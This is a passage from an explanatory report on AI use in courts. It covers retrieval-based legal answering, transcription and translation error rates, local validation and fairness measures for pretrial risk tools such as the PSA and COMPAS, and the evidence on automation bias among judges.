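2. When a question arrives, a program finds the date in it and excludes any version that was not in force on 3 March 2017.
3. The model names the statute that applies, here the Code of Criminal Procedure.
4. The program turns the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, compares it with similar lists for passages of the statute, and picks the six closest passages.
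5. The program gives the model the full sections containing those passages.
6. The model writes an answer from them, ideally that the officer acted unlawfully.

This supplies sources that the model's training text lacked and excludes versions that do not apply. Step 2 is essential. Accuracy dropped substantially when Prior and colleagues removed the date filter, because relevance alone does not distinguish the March rule from the August one.

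Retrieval, however, is limited by what the database contains. Settlements and unreported rulings will be missing from it, as they are from the training text. Germany has no official machine-readable archive of past versions of its statutes, so Prior and colleagues had to use a private website. Small jurisdictions have the most to gain from retrieval but may have even less material to put in the database. The search can also skew results towards some of the available sources, for instance by ranking highly cited courts above others.

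An outdated database can make a model's answers worse than having no database at all. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites an experiment by Ahmed and colleagues in which old documents led models to abandon answers they had previously got right. It also cites a test in which models updated statutes by working amendments into the text. They produced an exact match for 50% of single amendments and 21% of chains of amendments, so a court would be unwise to rely on a model's updates without checking them.

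The model can also misread what it receives. In the German test, GPT-5.1 with the database reached the right outcome on 83% of questions about new law, but its reasoning was fully correct on only 50%. A judge who copied the reasoning into a ruling would include errors more often than one would expect from the 83% figure. The Polish multiple-choice paper allows a cleaner comparison because two models received the same provisions. GPT-4.1's score rose from 72% without the provisions to 84% with them, while Claude 4 Sonnet's fell from 64% to 54%.

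Commercial products have had similar trouble. Karp and colleagues cite a study that found false or unsupported statements in 17% to 33% of answers from retrieval-based tools by Lexis and Westlaw, though those tools may have improved since. Ireland's Courts Service says in the newspaper article *'A powerful tool'* that it assessed a case assistant for judges in June 2026 and found it not fit for purpose. It had also held back other tools because their accuracy, completeness or risk was unacceptable.

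### Speech

Transcripts take longer to check than statutory references because a judge must listen to the recording, which takes as long as the original testimony did. In England and Wales, the government's Justice AI Unit is piloting live AI transcription to replace judges' handwritten notes. Documents prepared outside the court can also contain transcription errors. Hilborne (2026), in *Family justice “at risk from AI transcription tools”*, reported concerns that social workers' use of such tools was affecting the integrity of written documents and posed significant risks to family justice.

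The best-known evidence of unequal errors is a 2020 finding that speech recognition systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft made more errors for Black American speakers than for white ones. The gap was especially large for speakers of African American English, according to *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026). Those systems are now obsolete. Researchers often attribute such gaps to training recordings with too few speakers of the affected language variety.

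Transcription accuracy varies widely between languages and dialects. The usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number spoken. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) compared eleven systems and found rates below 5% on several European sets of recordings, but between 49% and 62% on Emirati Arabic. Some of the errors counted in Arabic may not be real, because its dialects have no standard spelling and a correct word can be marked wrong. Vocabulary matters as well as pronunciation. In *A Multi-Dialectal Dataset for German Dialect ASR and Dialect-to-Standard Speech Translation* (2025), OpenAI's Whisper model correctly transcribed 86% of the words that German dialects share with the standard language, but made errors on 63% of the words specific to a dialect.

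The kind of transcription error matters as much as the number. Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026), in *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*, ran a version of Whisper on recordings of 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester, nine of them from Punjabi-speaking backgrounds. About 10% of the transcript was wrong. Most errors replaced the speaker's words with others, and 88.5% of these replacements changed the meaning. Over a quarter changed the meaning while still making sense and sounding like the original, as when "I did look at that" became "I didn't look at that". There were about 200 such errors in 65 minutes of speech, or roughly three a minute.

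The system also produced words for 57 of the 69 passages that the researchers could not make out. A careful human transcriber would have marked these as inaudible, and a judge would have known that something was missing. The men spoke into good microphones in a quiet room, so the system would probably do worse in a courtroom. The study had no comparison group with standard accents, so it cannot show how much of the 10% was due to accent.

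Test results from Irish courts were much more encouraging. The Courts Service was worried about accents and local expressions, so it tested an AI transcription system on recordings from courthouses around the country. According to TheStory.ie's *Courts Service tested €170,000 AI transcription system* (2026), staff counted 585 errors in more than 30,000 words. The service put the word error rate at 2.2%, although those counts give a rate just under 2%. Poor audio caused far more trouble than regional accents.

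The published result is an average, with no breakdown by accent. If people with an unfamiliar accent spoke 5% of the words and the system got 15% of those wrong, against 1.5% for everyone else, the overall error rate would still be 2.2%. The Irish system is meant for searching long recordings, and the service tells users to check the audio before relying on a transcript. This helps with passages the search finds, but if the system has mistranscribed the word a judge is searching for, the search may find nothing, and the judge may conclude that the witness never said it.

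England and Wales have published less evidence on accuracy so far. The Law Gazette reported that the courts service would test the accuracy of its own system, Justice Transcribe, on Crown Court proceedings. Harrington and colleagues note that the Ministry of Justice regularly publishes the number of probation meetings the system has summarised and an estimate of the time saved, but nothing on accuracy.

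### Translation

Machine translation of speech can add errors to those made in transcription. If the transcript changes "I did" to "I didn't", the translation will be a fluent denial in the judge's language. The witness may not be able to read the translation and correct it. The people most likely to need translation may also speak the languages and dialects that speech systems handle worst.

Courts have produced fewer measurements for translation than for transcription. Ireland's Courts Service, which spends about €4 million a year on translation and interpreting, has been testing the accuracy of an AI alternative. The Irish Examiner's *Courts Service considers implementing AI translators in bid to save money* described the project as a proof of concept and gave no error rate. An average across all languages would be of little use to a judge, because good accuracy in Spanish is almost no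 evidence of good accuracy in Emirati Arabic.

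## How to check whether the data fits the court

A court can use its own records to check whether a risk assessment tool suits its defendants, ideally before any judge sees a score. The check has six steps, starting with the cheapest, so a court can reject a plainly unsuitable tool before paying for a study.

| Step | What the court needs | Reason not to use the tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Define the target population | A description of whom staff will score, on which charges, at which hearing, and what the score should predict | The developers built the tool for a different decision or outcome |
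| 2. Compare it with the development data | The developers' figures on place, period, charges, age, sex and ethnicity | The developers will not supply the figures, or their data contains almost nobody from a group that is common in this court |
| 3. Count outcomes in each group | Records of missed court dates and new arrests | The court has too few outcomes to test the tool, and no similar court can share data |
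| 4. Test the tool locally | Scores and outcomes for the same people | The tool ranks people little better than chance, or its predictions stay far from the observed rates even after recalibration |
| 5. Test it by group | The sex and ethnicity of each person | The same score means clearly different risks in different groups, and the court cannot correct for this |
| 6. Repeat the test | New cases, especially after a change in law or practice | The tool now fails step 4 or 5 |

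The last column allows for judgement, because a tool used to choose who gets a text message about a court date can be cruder than one used to help decide who goes to jail.

### Comparing the people

The target population rarely matches the county's population. In Pennington County, South Dakota, Native American people make up about 10% of residents but about 50% of the people in jail, according to *Local Validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota* (Zottola, Desmarais and Chen, 2025). The right comparison for a tool's development data is with the people whom staff will score, not the census. In Pennington County those are people booked on new local charges or on a presentence warrant, but not people booked for breaking probation or held for another county.

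The charges covered by the data also have to match those the court scores. Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025) point out in *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* that Bernalillo County in New Mexico uses the PSA only for felonies, whereas most places also use it for lesser charges. Good results from a county that scores everyone might therefore not hold there. The court's use of the score has to match its intended purpose as well. Carlson borrows the medical term "off-label" for using a tool on a decision its developers did not have in mind, such as setting a sentence with a score meant for planning supervision.

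The second step depends on the developers' cooperation. The data behind COMPAS is proprietary, so a court cannot complete this step unless the company shares the figures privately.

A close match between a tool's data and a court's cases does not prove that the tool will work. Two counties with the same mix of ages, charges and ethnic groups can differ in how quickly prosecutors drop weak cases, and so in how long people have to miss a court date. A tool can also do well despite a poor match, as Static-99R did on Dutch sex offenders with its old North American data. The comparison can rule out the worst tools and show which groups need the most careful testing, but only checking predictions against outcomes can show whether a tool works.

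### How many outcomes are enough

Suppose a court tests a tool on 40 women who did not reoffend, and the tool flagged 12 of them. The false positive rate is 30%, but another 40 women from the same county would probably have produced a different figure. The standard 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 40) = 0.14,

or about 14 percentage points. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 44%, so the tool might wrongly flag one woman in six or more than two in five. Testing four times as many women would only halve the margin, to 7 points. And since women who reoffend do not count towards this rate, a court where 30% of women reoffend needs records on about 57 women to get 40 who did not.

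Comparing two groups takes still more people, because both rates are uncertain. With 40 non-reoffenders in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about 20 points. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, a study of Florida scores by the American newsroom ProPublica, found a 21-point difference between the false positive rates of Black and White defendants. That difference set off a worldwide argument, yet it would barely exceed the margin of error in a test with 40 non-reoffenders per group. To measure a difference to within 5 points, a court would need roughly 650 non-reoffenders in each group.

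The test also needs enough people who reoffend. *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) cites guidelines that call for at least 100 outcomes in any test, which means 500 people if a fifth of them reoffend. The same minimum makes sense for each group. A county that releases 1,000 people a year, including 100 women of whom 20 reoffend, would need five years to record 100 women who reoffended, and by then its oldest records would be becoming outdated. It could pool its data with neighbouring counties, though the test would then be less local. If it can't do that, it should report that it does not know how well the tool works for women, because reporting "no significant difference" would be technically true but very misleading.

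### What published tests can tell a court

Most courts that consider a well-known tool will find that someone has already tested it elsewhere. In *Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments* (2021), Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues reviewed 11 studies available by the end of 2018. They found AUCs of 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial tools and rated the tools' predictions as typically good to excellent. For tools used at sentencing, Fazel and colleagues found 36 studies covering nearly 600,000 people. In the 16 studies that had more than 500 people and no developer among the authors, AUCs ranged from 0.57, which is only slightly better than chance, to 0.75.

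Labels such as "good" are not much help because researchers define them so differently. New Mexico researchers described AUCs of 0.57 to 0.64 for the PSA as "fair to good". Northpointe, which developed COMPAS and now trades as Equivant, has cited a rule of thumb that classes AUCs of 0.60 to 0.70 as low to moderate. Fazel and colleagues used no AUC thresholds for this reason, but they still described the tools' overall performance as "poor to moderate".

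The reviews contain less evidence on calibration, which is whether about 20% of the people given a "20% risk" go on to reoffend. Only two of the 36 sentencing studies reported it, both for Static-99, the older form of Static-99R, so a court will usually find nothing in the literature on whether a tool has been well calibrated anywhere. In the larger study, the tool predicted 1.9 times as many reoffenders as there were. In the other, the ratio was 1.3, but the sample was too small to rule out perfect calibration.

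It also matters who did the testing. Small studies and studies by a tool's own developers typically reported higher AUCs, and for two of the 11 tools in the review, only the developers had published tests. Fazel and colleagues judged that 14 of the 16 large independent studies had a high risk of bias, often because researchers lost track of people who had moved to another state. They admit that their checklist, which comes from medicine, may be too strict for crime data. They also present OxRec as a better-quality tool, citing an AUC of 0.76, but Fazel led the team that built it, so their own warning about developers applies here. On Dutch records, OxRec's AUC was 0.68.

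Policy Research Associates, an American research company, concludes that most pretrial tools predict accurately and work equally well across race and gender, and that no tool is much better than the rest. It still advises every jurisdiction to run a local test, and Zottola and colleagues' study for the company in Pennington County supports this advice.

### Testing on the court's own cases

Zottola and colleagues list a dozen earlier validations of the PSA, in places including Los Angeles and Kentucky, none of which rated any of its scores below "fair". But in Pennington County, the score for new arrests was fair and the score for missing court was poor, meaning it did not separate people likely to miss court from people likely to attend. The researchers advised the county to stop using that score to set release conditions and to use it, if at all, only to offer voluntary help getting to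 court.

This advice came in January 2025, more than six years after the county started using the tool. A court can test a tool sooner. The PSA requires only criminal records, so staff could have scored several hundred closed cases in 2018 and compared the scores with the outcomes. For a tool that relies on a questionnaire, staff can score new defendants and keep the results from judges until the outcomes are known. It also helps to test before judges see any scores because, once a court acts on them, people with high scores may get reminders and supervision that stop them from missing court, which would make an accurate tool look inaccurate.

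A local test depends on the quality of the local records. Pennington County supplied 20,326 cases, but Zottola and colleagues could use only 4,570. Of the rest, 8,320 were still open, 2,956 had bail set but no record of who had paid it, and 1,568 had no information about bond. The researchers also left out cases that ended early and people who stayed in jail. The remaining people had all been released on a promise to return. They were probably lower-risk than average, and it is harder to rank people by risk when their risks are similar. The score for missing court might therefore perform better on everyone who gets released, and the researchers recommend a second study with a broader sample. They also had no data on how long each person was free, and someone whose case lasts a year has far more chances to miss court than someone whose case lasts a week.

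Severson and colleagues had similar trouble in December 2025, when they tested the PSA across New Mexico. Records were reliable enough in only two of six judicial districts, which cut the sample from 53,268 felony cases to 10,872. (Their report gives the second district as the Thirteenth in one place, the Twelfth in another and the Eleventh in a third, which is awkward for a study of local fit.) In those two districts, the scores clearly sorted people by risk:

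| | Lowest risk score | Highest risk score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attended court | 90% | 48.5% |
| No new criminal activity | 92% | about 60% |

Predictions of violence were weaker. Severson and colleagues recommend that New Mexico keep using the tool. That is reasonable for the two districts with good data, but the tool still hasn't been tested separately in the other four.

Tables of outcomes by score are more useful to a judge than an AUC, because a judge who sees the highest score can look up how often people with that score attended court. The court can also detect poor calibration by comparing the tables with the rates the tool predicted. But a local test, like the data used to build any tool, cannot show what detained people would have done, and it counts arrests instead of offences.

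### Testing by group

A tool can work well on average but badly for some groups. One way to check is to calculate the AUC for each group, which shows whether the tool ranks people less accurately in some groups than in others. Another is to compare groups at each score, to see whether a 4 means the same risk for a woman as for a man. In Pennington County, both PSA scores ranked white people more accurately than Native American people, and men more accurately than women. The same score for missing court also meant different risks in different groups.

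This step needs data that many courts do not have. Race or ethnicity was missing for 64.6% of the New Mexico sample, so Severson and colleagues could not make the comparison. Bernalillo County, which they did not include, has better records. In *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*, Severson and Ferguson found that the county's scores for missing court and new crime worked about equally well across racial groups, but that the flag for violent crime performed poorly for Black defendants, a problem that a court checking only the two scores would have missed.

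Desmarais and colleagues also found generally similar results across ethnic groups, apart from three comparisons in which tools did notably worse for defendants of colour. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi observe, however, that a review comparing error rates might have reached a different conclusion. When base rates differ between groups, a tool that passes one test of fairness will generally fail another.

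### Why the fairness measures conflict

Let p be the base rate of a group, PPV the positive predictive value and FPR the false positive rate. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of people who reoffend whom the tool flags. In a group of N people, the tool correctly flags TPR × p × N. For each correct flag it makes (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so a PPV of 60% means two wrong flags for every three correct ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − p) × N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

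FPR = [p/(1−p)] × [(1−PPV)/PPV] × TPR

In the example of 100 released people near the beginning, p was 30%, PPV 60% and TPR 70%. The formula gives 3/7 × 2/3 × 0.7 = 20%, which matches the false positive rate in that example.

Chouldechova (2017) used this identity in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* to explain the argument over COMPAS. If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different base rates, the second and third factors are equal and the first is not, so the false positive rates must differ unless the tool never flags anyone wrongly. Short of that, no improvement in the data or the programming can make all three measures equal across the groups.

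The same conflict affects tools that give a range of scores instead of a simple flag, as *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves. If a tool is calibrated, the scores in a group, written as probabilities, must add up to the number of people in it who reoffend. Let x be the average score of people who do not reoffend and y the average score of people who do. Calibration then requires

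(1−p) × x + p × y = p.

In a group with a base rate of 50%, this means x = 1 − y. With a base rate of 25%, it means x = (1 − y)/3. Both x and y can be the same in the two groups only if x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction.

### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016 ProPublica published an analysis of people in Broward County, Florida, whom COMPAS had scored before trial in 2013 and 2014. Its reporters looked up who was arrested for a new offence within two years. They counted a medium or high score as a flag.

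| | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (p) | 51% | 39% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | 63% | 59% |
| True positive rate (TPR) | 72% | 52% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | 45% | 23% |

ProPublica called COMPAS biased because, among people who were not rearrested, it had flagged Black defendants almost twice as often as White ones. Northpointe answered that the tool was unbiased because flagged defendants in both groups were rearrested at about the same rate, as the PPV row shows. ProPublica replied that this was the view of the company's customers, mainly judges, and that a defendant wrongly classed as a future criminal would see it very differently.

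Both sides calculated correctly. If COMPAS had a PPV and TPR of 60% in both groups, the last two factors of the identity would multiply to 0.4 for everyone, and the false positive rates would be 42% for Black defendants and 26% for White ones. This gap is large, but the real one is larger because COMPAS also caught a larger share of Black reoffenders than of White ones. If COMPAS instead had a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 30% in both groups, 68% of flagged Black defendants would reoffend, compared with 56% of flagged White ones. A judge who treated all flags alike would then overestimate the risk of White defendants relative to Black ones.

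*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) identified a serious mistake in ProPublica's data. The reporters meant to include only people with two years of records, but they also kept people with shorter records if they had been rearrested. This added 998 extra reoffenders and raised the overall base rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. With the mistake corrected, the base rates are 43% for Black defendants and 30% for White defendants, and the PPVs fall to 55% and 49%, so a flag was right only about half the time. The false positive rates do not change, because they depend only on people who did not reoffend. ProPublica's main finding therefore stands, and so does the conflict. Northpointe's statisticians used the same data without noticing the mistake. A county that applies different cut-off dates to reoffenders and others will inflate its figures in the same way.

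The harm from a false positive depends on what the court does with a flag. If a flag adds 30 days in jail, ProPublica's rates mean an average of 13.5 extra days for Black defendants who would not have been rearrested and 7 for White ones. Chouldechova shows that the gap between these averages always equals the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the extra penalty. If a flag brings only an offer of help, a wrong flag does little harm, and the people the tool misses have more reason to complain.

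Barenstein notes that other researchers doubt whether comparing error rates is useful. A common objection is that a group with more people just above the line for "high risk" will have more false positives even if every score is accurate. This is correct if the base rates reflect actual offending, but they are rates of arrest, which uneven policing can distort.

A court can't use a formula to choose between these measures. Judges need calibration for each group to interpret a score, and the court needs the error rates to see who is harmed by its mistakes. The court should publish both, but before seeing any results it should decide which difference would make it reject the tool, and how large a difference. Otherwise supporters and opponents can each pick the measure that suits them, as happened with COMPAS.

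### When to repeat the test

National guidelines in the United States recommend a local validation about every five years, but some changes should prompt an earlier one. Carlson gives the example of a new rule that judges must consider whether the alleged crime involved violence. A release tool that ignores violence would then be outdated, even if it did well in its last test.

A repeat test can find problems that the overall figures hide. The PSA's AUCs in Bernalillo County stayed about the same between the 2021 study and the later one, which covered 22,387 cases up to June 2023. But the later study found that the age factors in the scores for new crime and violence were almost unrelated to the outcomes there. A county with this result could ask whether those factors should still add points to the scores.

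The test period also has to be representative. A California law, SB 36, required pretrial agencies to validate their tools by July 2021 and regularly after that. Sonoma County (2023) used cases from July 2020 to January 2022 for its second validation, and warned that the pandemic had probably changed the number and kind of people in the programme. A tool could pass a test on those cases and fail in a normal year, or the reverse.

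Between full tests, a court can monitor the facts that go into the scores with little effort, as Carlson suggests. If 20% of defendants had a pending charge when the court tested its tool and 35% have one now, the target population has changed and the tool is due for another test. The court can detect this change early because it doesn't have to wait for outcomes. However, this monitoring will not reveal a change in how the facts relate to risk, such as a pending charge becoming a weaker sign of risk.

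### Checking tools that read and write text

For text tools, the target population is cases and documents. The same steps apply, but someone first has to decide what the right answers are. Whether a person was rearrested is a matter of fact, but a court file does not show whether the judge decided the case correctly.

A court's past rulings may contain errors, so using them as the correct answers when testing a tool can give badly misleading results. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes a generative assistant built for the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. It checks debt cases in which the defendant never responded and the company that bought the debt wants to win by default. Court staff have about four minutes for each file. The court had granted all 92 requests in the researchers' sample, although six had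 defects that should have prevented a judgment. If these rulings were treated as correct, a program that approved every request would score 100%, and one that caught the six defective requests would score lower.

The alternative is fresh expert labelling, in which qualified people decide the cases again with more time and clear instructions. Worledge and colleagues did it as follows:

1. Lawyers on the team turned the statute into a list of requirements, such as proof of the date of the last payment, and revised the instructions several times with the court's judges and attorneys.
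2. A lawyer trained law students to apply the list.
3. Three students reviewed each of 188 files independently, taking 14 minutes per file on average.
4. The answer that at least two of the three gave became the correct one.
5. The team used 20 files to develop the assistant and kept the other 168 for testing it.

The fifth step matters because developers adjust a tool until it does well on the files they have, so only files they have not used give a reliable result.

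Fresh labels are not perfect either. Pairs of students agreed 92% of the time on whether the file proved the balance of the debt, but nearly all the files met this requirement, so students who ticked "satisfied" almost automatically would have agreed about 84% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was only 0.50, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If experts often disagree about a requirement, a court cannot judge a tool's accuracy on it with much confidence.

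Rare defects are also hard to test for. Every file contained a valid sworn declaration, so the test could not show whether the assistant would notice a missing one. A court could add files with known defects to check whether the tool catches them, but this would not measure how often such defects occur.

A court can look for prejudice by changing only the name in a file and checking whether the output changes. This isolates the effect of the name, whereas real groups of defendants may have cases that differ in many ways. Worledge and colleagues ran each of 155 files through an AI assistant eight times, with names that Americans tend to associate with Asian, Black, Hispanic or White men or women. The assistant's average accuracy differed by at most 0.8 percentage points between the groups they compared.

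A small observed difference could mean that a test was too small to find a larger one. The researchers therefore used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference above a chosen size, and ruled out differences of more than 2 points. Courts could use the same approach for risk scores instead of treating "no significant difference" as proof of fairness.

Swapping names tests only for bias triggered by the name. The debt files kept the same addresses and shopping records, which a language model might also associate with a group. The task also gave prejudice little chance to affect the answers, since the assistant had to find dates and amounts and quote the page where it found them. A court that plans to ask an assistant whether a witness seems credible would have to run the test again on that question.

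## Why people follow a tool that is wrong

Even a tool that passes local validation is sometimes wrong, and courts count on the judge to notice. People in that position often miss the errors. Researchers first described this problem, called automation bias, in cockpit crews. A pilot who sees no warning light, for example, may stop scanning the dials.

### Wrong advice and missing warnings

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka distinguished two kinds of error in 1996, and *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (Kazim and Tomlinson, 2023) applies the distinction to decisions by public officials. A commission error is acting on a tool's wrong advice, as when a judge detains someone because of a mistakenly high risk score even though the rest of the file supports release. An omission error is missing a problem because the tool did not flag it. For example, if a citation checker flags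 three invented cases in a brief but misses a fourth, a clerk who deals with only those three makes an omission error.

Tools that make recommendations tend to cause commission errors, and tools that raise alerts tend to cause omission errors. A risk score can cause both, because a judge may treat a low score as the absence of a warning. Omission errors are probably harder to find afterwards, since the record contains no bad advice to compare with the outcome.

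Relying on a tool can make a decision worse even when the tool's output is correct. None of the PSA's nine factors covers how jail would affect a defendant's job or children, so a judge who relies only on an accurate score has not considered those effects.

A 2012 review of 74 papers, which Kazim and Tomlinson cite, found automation bias in many fields. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes a medical experiment in which prescribing errors rose by 56.9% when the software wrongly indicated that a drug did not suit the patient. Experiments with crime predictions have found weaker effects. In one, people who saw a program's predictions of reoffending changed their own in only 7% of cases, perhaps because the researchers had told them the program was right just 68% of the time.

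Researchers have proposed several causes, and only some of the evidence comes from judges.

| Cause | Main source of evidence | Evidence from judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limited attention and workload | Aviation, medicine and laboratory tasks | Indirect: judges setting bail used few of the facts they had |
| Trust in a usually accurate tool | Laboratory tasks | Inferred from other people |
| Anchoring on a first number or draft | Medicine and mock trials | Direct, but the anchors did not come from AI |
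| Fluent text | Reasoning puzzles | Inferred from other people |
| Fear of blame | Bail decisions | Direct, with risk assessment tools |
| Prejudice | Mock decisions about teachers | Some, from bail decisions |

### Attention and workload

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) say in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that psychologists mostly treat automation bias as a problem of misplaced attention. The paper lists many things that can affect the bias, including tiredness, training, screen design and whether anyone will hold the user accountable.

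People are more likely to rely on a system when several tasks compete for their attention. Kazim and Tomlinson add that this can also happen with a single task if the output is hard to verify, or when people have too little to do and stop concentrating. Workload seems to affect reliance separately from trust, so an overloaded person may follow a system without trusting it much. Telling judges that a tool is unreliable may therefore not be enough to solve the problem.

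Even a little extra work can discourage people from correcting a tool's mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggested labels for data. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra work. A clerk is in a similar position if accepting an AI summary takes one click but disputing it means opening a 200-page file.

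The evidence on time pressure is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, found that AI predictions influenced people's final judgements more when time was short. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people reasoning puzzles and let them consult a chatbot designed to give some wrong answers. With 30 seconds per puzzle, people who consulted it followed 72% of its wrong answers, against 75% with no time limit. The hurried group got more puzzles wrong overall, but not because of any difference in how selectively they trusted the chatbot.

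Judges took mental shortcuts long before they had software. They claim to weigh many factors when they set bail, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study in which judges relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In a later experiment, a rule with only two factors best described how three quarters of the participants decided. So when a judge relies on a risk score, the score may be replacing the prosecutor's opinion rather than a careful reading of the file.

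Judges may also take more care than people solving puzzles. Studies suggest that people examine a system's output more closely when missing something would have serious consequences.

### Trust in a tool that is usually right

In one set of experiments that Kazim and Tomlinson describe, people trusted an automated aid before they had any experience with it. Once they saw it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable aid. But when the researchers explained why the aid might make mistakes, people's trust increased again, whether or not the aid was reliable.

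Someone who checks a tool that is right nine times out of ten will usually find nothing wrong. It is reasonable for them to check less often, and the tool would save a court no time if they didn't. But the tool's errors may be concentrated in one kind of case, and the user's trust comes from the other kinds.

Feedback could make people less likely to follow a tool that is wrong. In another of Shaw and Nave's experiments, some people earned money for correct answers and learned immediately whether each answer was right. When they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42% of the time, compared with 20% for people without the money and feedback.

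Judges get little feedback on whether a score was right, and it is lopsided. A judge who detains someone because of a wrong high score never finds out it was wrong, because the person has no chance to show they would have behaved well if released. But if a judge ignores a high score and the person commits a crime after release, the judge may read about it in the newspaper. Experience on the bench could therefore make high scores seem more accurate than they are.

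Professional training does not necessarily prevent misplaced trust either. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts student work with a deliberately wrong score, labelled as coming from either a person or an AI system. The experts were more than 1,300 teachers in Greece, PsyPost reported. When the score was too harsh, the teachers' revised marks were 22% further from the objective mark if the score was labelled as coming from AI than if it was labelled as coming from a person. The work and the score were the same under both labels, so the label alone made the teachers correct the error less fully.

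### The first number or draft

Anchoring is the tendency to start from the first piece of information one receives and adjust too little. In court, a tool's output is often that first piece of information, because the judge sees a score or draft and then accepts or changes it.

Agudo and colleagues asked 150 laypeople in Spain to judge defendants in three invented criminal cases. In each case, participants read seven witness statements that all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence. They also saw an assessment from a fictitious AI system, which was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third. Half gave their verdict before seeing the AI assessment, and half gave it afterwards. In the third case, 66% of those who judged first were correct, compared with 37% of those who saw the wrong assessment first.

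Only 17% of all participants agreed with the tool's wrong assessment. However, they could rate the probability of guilt as high, medium or low, and many chose "medium". They seem to have compromised between the witnesses and the tool.

Anchoring on the first number cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the wrong assessment also influenced the people who had judged first. Their accuracy fell from 66% to 43% after they saw it.

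The three-option scale also makes the effect look dramatic. In a second experiment, 260 people rated guilt in nine cases from 0 to 100. Where the witnesses pointed to innocence, the average rating was 18 among people who judged first and 28 among people who had seen the wrong AI assessment. That is a real shift, but most people would still take 28 to mean "probably innocent".

Judges are prone to anchoring too. Thomson Reuters cites a study of 167 federal magistrate judges in which anchoring and other biases affected their decisions, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list several more experiments with similar results. None of these used an AI output as the anchor, but if an irrelevant number from a lawyer can influence judges, a plausible one from a computer probably can too. It is less certain that these findings extend from numbers to draft rulings. A judge who edits a draft may keep its structure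 and its choice of issues, which are harder to notice than a number.

Professional experience offers some protection against following a tool that is wrong. In the pathology experiment, more experienced people relied on the AI less, although *Stuck on Suggestions* warns that they may also reject good advice. People who relied on the AI more also tended to be more confident in their decisions, so a judge's confidence is a poor guide to whether the tool has misled them.

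### Fluent text

Unlike a risk score, a generative assistant gives reasons, in the sort of prose a competent lawyer would write. The examiners who were at first inclined to believe GPT-4.1's flawed Polish judgment were reacting to this lawyerly reasoning.

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, the chatbot confidently gave either the right answer or a tempting wrong one. People who consulted it followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. People with access to the chatbot rated their confidence at 77%, compared with 65% for people without it, even though about half its answers were wrong. Their confidence did not fall noticeably when they happened to receive more wrong answers.

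Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting the machine's answer as one's own with hardly any scrutiny. People who trusted AI more were more likely to do it, and people who scored higher on a short reasoning test were less likely to. Judges would presumably do well on that test, so the 80% may be too high for them.

The experiment does not show how much of the effect came from fluency. That would require giving other people the same wrong answers in clumsy or hesitant language. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests a related explanation, that people who attribute knowledge or intelligence to an AI system may rely on it more. The evidence it discusses does not establish that one causes the other.

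### Fear of blame

A judge can also follow a recommendation without believing it. If a released defendant commits a serious crime, a judge who ignored the advice is easier to criticise than one who followed it.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, tested this on American bail judges. The judges saw the same risk predictions throughout but received an explicit recommendation only in some cases. Recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. The recommendations added no new prediction about the defendant, so Albright suggests that they gave judges "cover" by making a mistake less damaging to them. That cover is imperfect, since Edward French's sister blamed Judge Reardon for releasing Lamonte Mims even though Reardon had followed the recommendation. The added leniency may well have been an improvement, so the result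 shows that the recommendations influenced judges, not that judges relied on them too much.

Fear of blame can also lead to harsher decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before an election, judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon after the vote. Limited attention does not explain this well, unless campaigning left the judges with less time to read files.

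This cause differs from the others because the judge may have noticed the error. A warning about automation bias would not help a judge who already suspects that the tool is wrong but does not want to be the one who overruled it.

### Advice that fits a prejudice

Some people follow a tool selectively, depending on whom the advice concerns. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for this in three Dutch experiments with 2,854 participants in total. Participants played school board members deciding whether to renew teachers' contracts. For each teacher, they received a written evaluation and a number predicting future performance. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had produced the number and others that a human expert had.

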